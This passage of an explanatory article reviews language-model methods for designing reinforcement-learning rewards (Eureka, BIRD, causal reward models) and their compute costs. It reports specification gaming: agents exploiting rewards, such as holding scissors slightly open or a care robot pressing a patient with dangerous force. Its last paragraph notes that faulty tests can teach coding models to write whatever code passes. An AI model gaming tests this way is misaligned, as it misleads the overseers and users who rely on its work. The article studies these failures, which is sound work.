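A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task. This produced up to 400 candidate rewards per task, or up to 11,600 across the 29 tasks they tested.

Eureka uses the environment's source code, so nobody has to write a set of Python classes, although a script still has to extract the relevant parts. It handles faulty code by writing 16 programs at once. If half of all programs crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash is about 1 in 65,000. In every environment, at least one program in the first batch worked.

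The list of values in step 3 matters because the task metric alone doesn't show which term to change. If an agent scores badly while its reward for approaching the object keeps rising, that term is probably fine and another one needs to change. The values also reflect the learning algorithm, which can affect how well a reward works, as the Hungry Thirsty experiments showed.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the revisions with a simulated hand that has to turn an object. GPT-4's first program added the distance between fingertips and object to the reward, so the hand earned more by staying away. A later version replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which is largest at contact. It also gained a term that the code calls a penalty for spinning:

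```
if spin > 0.5:  subtract 0.2·exp(−5·(spin − 0.5))
```

This term subtracts almost 0.2 from the reward when the spin is just above 0.5, but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so it hardly affects an object that spins fast. A person reading its name would expect the penalty to grow with the spin. The search keeps such a term if the agents trained with it score well.

### Better than the experts, after hundreds of attempts

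Eureka reports that its rewards outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks. In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards are equal or better on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the other. Those 24 tasks are 83% of 29, so the 83% figure seems to include tasks on which Eureka only matched the expert rewards.

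Ma and colleagues put Eureka at a disadvantage by using learning settings that other people had tuned for the expert rewards. But Eureka also had an advantage, because its search could try hundreds of rewards and chose among them by the same metric that decided the final comparison. The result therefore shows what a language model can achieve with a large number of training runs, but it doesn't show that the model can write a better reward than an expert at the first attempt.

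Eureka also produced a reward with which a simulated five-fingered hand learned to spin a pen rapidly. Ma and colleagues describe this as a first. The hand learned to do this through a curriculum, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty.

Many of the individual drafts are poor. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, examined rewards that Eureka generated for the 20 two-handed tasks. They found that 21.2% gave the agent no useful signal, so both its reward and its success rate stayed near zero. Another 10.4% led the agent to collect a high reward while failing the task. In a scissors task, for example, one reward was given for the scissors being open, and the agent collected it by holding them slightly open without completing the task.

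Yang and colleagues are promoting a competing method, and they ran Eureka with a DeepSeek model instead of GPT-4. Their percentages cover all the generated rewards, not just the ones the search selected. If the success test is sound, the search will discard a reward that makes the agent fail, but only after training an agent on it.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Dozens of papers have since proposed changes to this loop, each tested with its own language model, learning algorithm and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, presents a benchmark called BIRD that puts 14 methods into one framework. Some of the newer methods change how the search stores its attempts. REvolve (2025) keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single winner, and RF-Agent (2025) arranges rewards in a tree so it can return to an earlier branch. CARD (2025) tries to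 reduce the number of training runs by checking whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures. RDA (2026) works without a task metric and has a vision-language model rate images of the trained robot. LIMEN (2026) writes the agent's observations as well as its reward.

The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method could train 40 policies per search, except CARD, which trained four. REvolve did best overall, though it did worse than RDA on HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse than the other methods, but by less than you would expect given that it trained a tenth as many policies.

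They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- using the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether the agent succeeded at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

This list includes neither the environment's source code nor feedback on each reward term, which are two of Eureka's main ideas. This suggests that an idea that helps in one system may not help in another, though many of the effects were inconclusive, so both ideas may still be useful. The researchers then added five simple choices to RDA step by step. The resulting method ranked second of eight without using the task metric during its search, and a version that used a benchmark signal ranked first.

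The search doesn't seem to be converging on the reward that an expert would write. The researchers measured the distance between the generated rewards and the hand-written ones, on a scale where 0 means both have the same best policies. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the rewards from three of the methods were at a distance of about 0.2, compared with about 0.65 for random rewards. The distance did not shrink over five rounds and was almost unrelated to how well the agents did.

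### Training is still the expensive part

By 2026, a language model could draft a plausible reward with little help. While developing their method, the BIRD researchers checked whether each candidate reward gave an expert robot a higher score than one acting at random. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed. But passing such a check is little indication of how well an agent will learn. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot presses a button, all eight programs passed the basic checks. Agents trained on the best program succeeded 89% of the time, while agents trained on the worst never succeeded.

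These methods therefore require computing time for training. Text2Reward's policies each took between half an hour and ten hours to train on a single graphics chip. The 93 BIRD searches on HumanoidBench took about 2,200 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly a day on one chip per search. Averaged over all the tasks, a BIRD search used about 130 language model calls and 1.5 million tokens. Each search also used forty training runs, which a person adjusting a reward by hand would rarely do.

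Dividing the training runs differently between rounds doesn't much reduce how many are needed. With 16 candidates in total, it made no clear difference on seven of ten tasks whether Eureka wrote them all at once or revised them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results, so feedback from training helps when the first drafts are not good enough.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid the later rounds. They first train agents on many weightings of the reward terms in 14 tasks and use the results to estimate which terms affect success. For a new task, they give the language model these estimated links, and it leaves out terms that have no path to success. On six new tasks, the resulting agents succeeded 85% of the time on average, without any revisions. When the language model had to guess the links itself, the average fell to 9%.

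This moves much of the computation to an earlier stage. Yang and colleagues report that one round of an ordinary search takes about an hour on eight graphics chips, so four rounds of Eureka use about 32 chip-hours per task. Their method saves that time on each new task, but it needs initial training on 14 other tasks, and an agent still has to learn from the final reward. It works only if the new task depends on quantities that those tasks covered.

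The environment also needs preparation. A simulator already records the position of every object, and its source code contains the variable names the language model needs. A physical environment provides neither. When Xie and colleagues moved two of their cube policies to a physical arm, they needed a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to estimate where the cubes were.

### High scores for bad behaviour

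The hardest part to automate is deciding which trained agent is best. In the BIRD comparison, the methods that use a benchmark signal ranked rewards by success on Meta-World and by return under the environment's original, hand-written reward on the other three sets of tasks. The language model never saw the hand-written reward, but these methods still used it to choose among the new rewards.

Two of the BIRD researchers checked whether high scores meant good behaviour by rating 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. A correlation of 1 between their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores would mean the same ranking. The two correlated at 0.78 on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

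The two low figures have different causes. On Assistax, the video often doesn't show whether the robot's tool is touching the patient, so the raters may have been wrong. On HumanoidBench, the score rewards a humanoid for staying upright and moving forward, even if it flails rather than walks. The nine high-scoring but unnatural policies described earlier came from these tasks. Of 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible.

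A search that ranks agents only by a hand-written reward can keep a policy that would be dangerous outside a simulation. One Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on such a reward, but at one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate measure of what patients would prefer.

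Replacing the score with a model's rating of the video doesn't yet solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 rated poor policies about as accurately as the human raters did. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. The model was therefore least reliable when choosing among the best candidates. It also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves.

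Models that write software also depend on success tests. In the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a model changes a software project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. The benchmark evaluates finished models, so this estimate does not cover the tests that developers use as rewards during training. A faulty test would do more damage in training than in a benchmark because, besides giving a wrong score, it would teach the model to write whatever code the test accepts.
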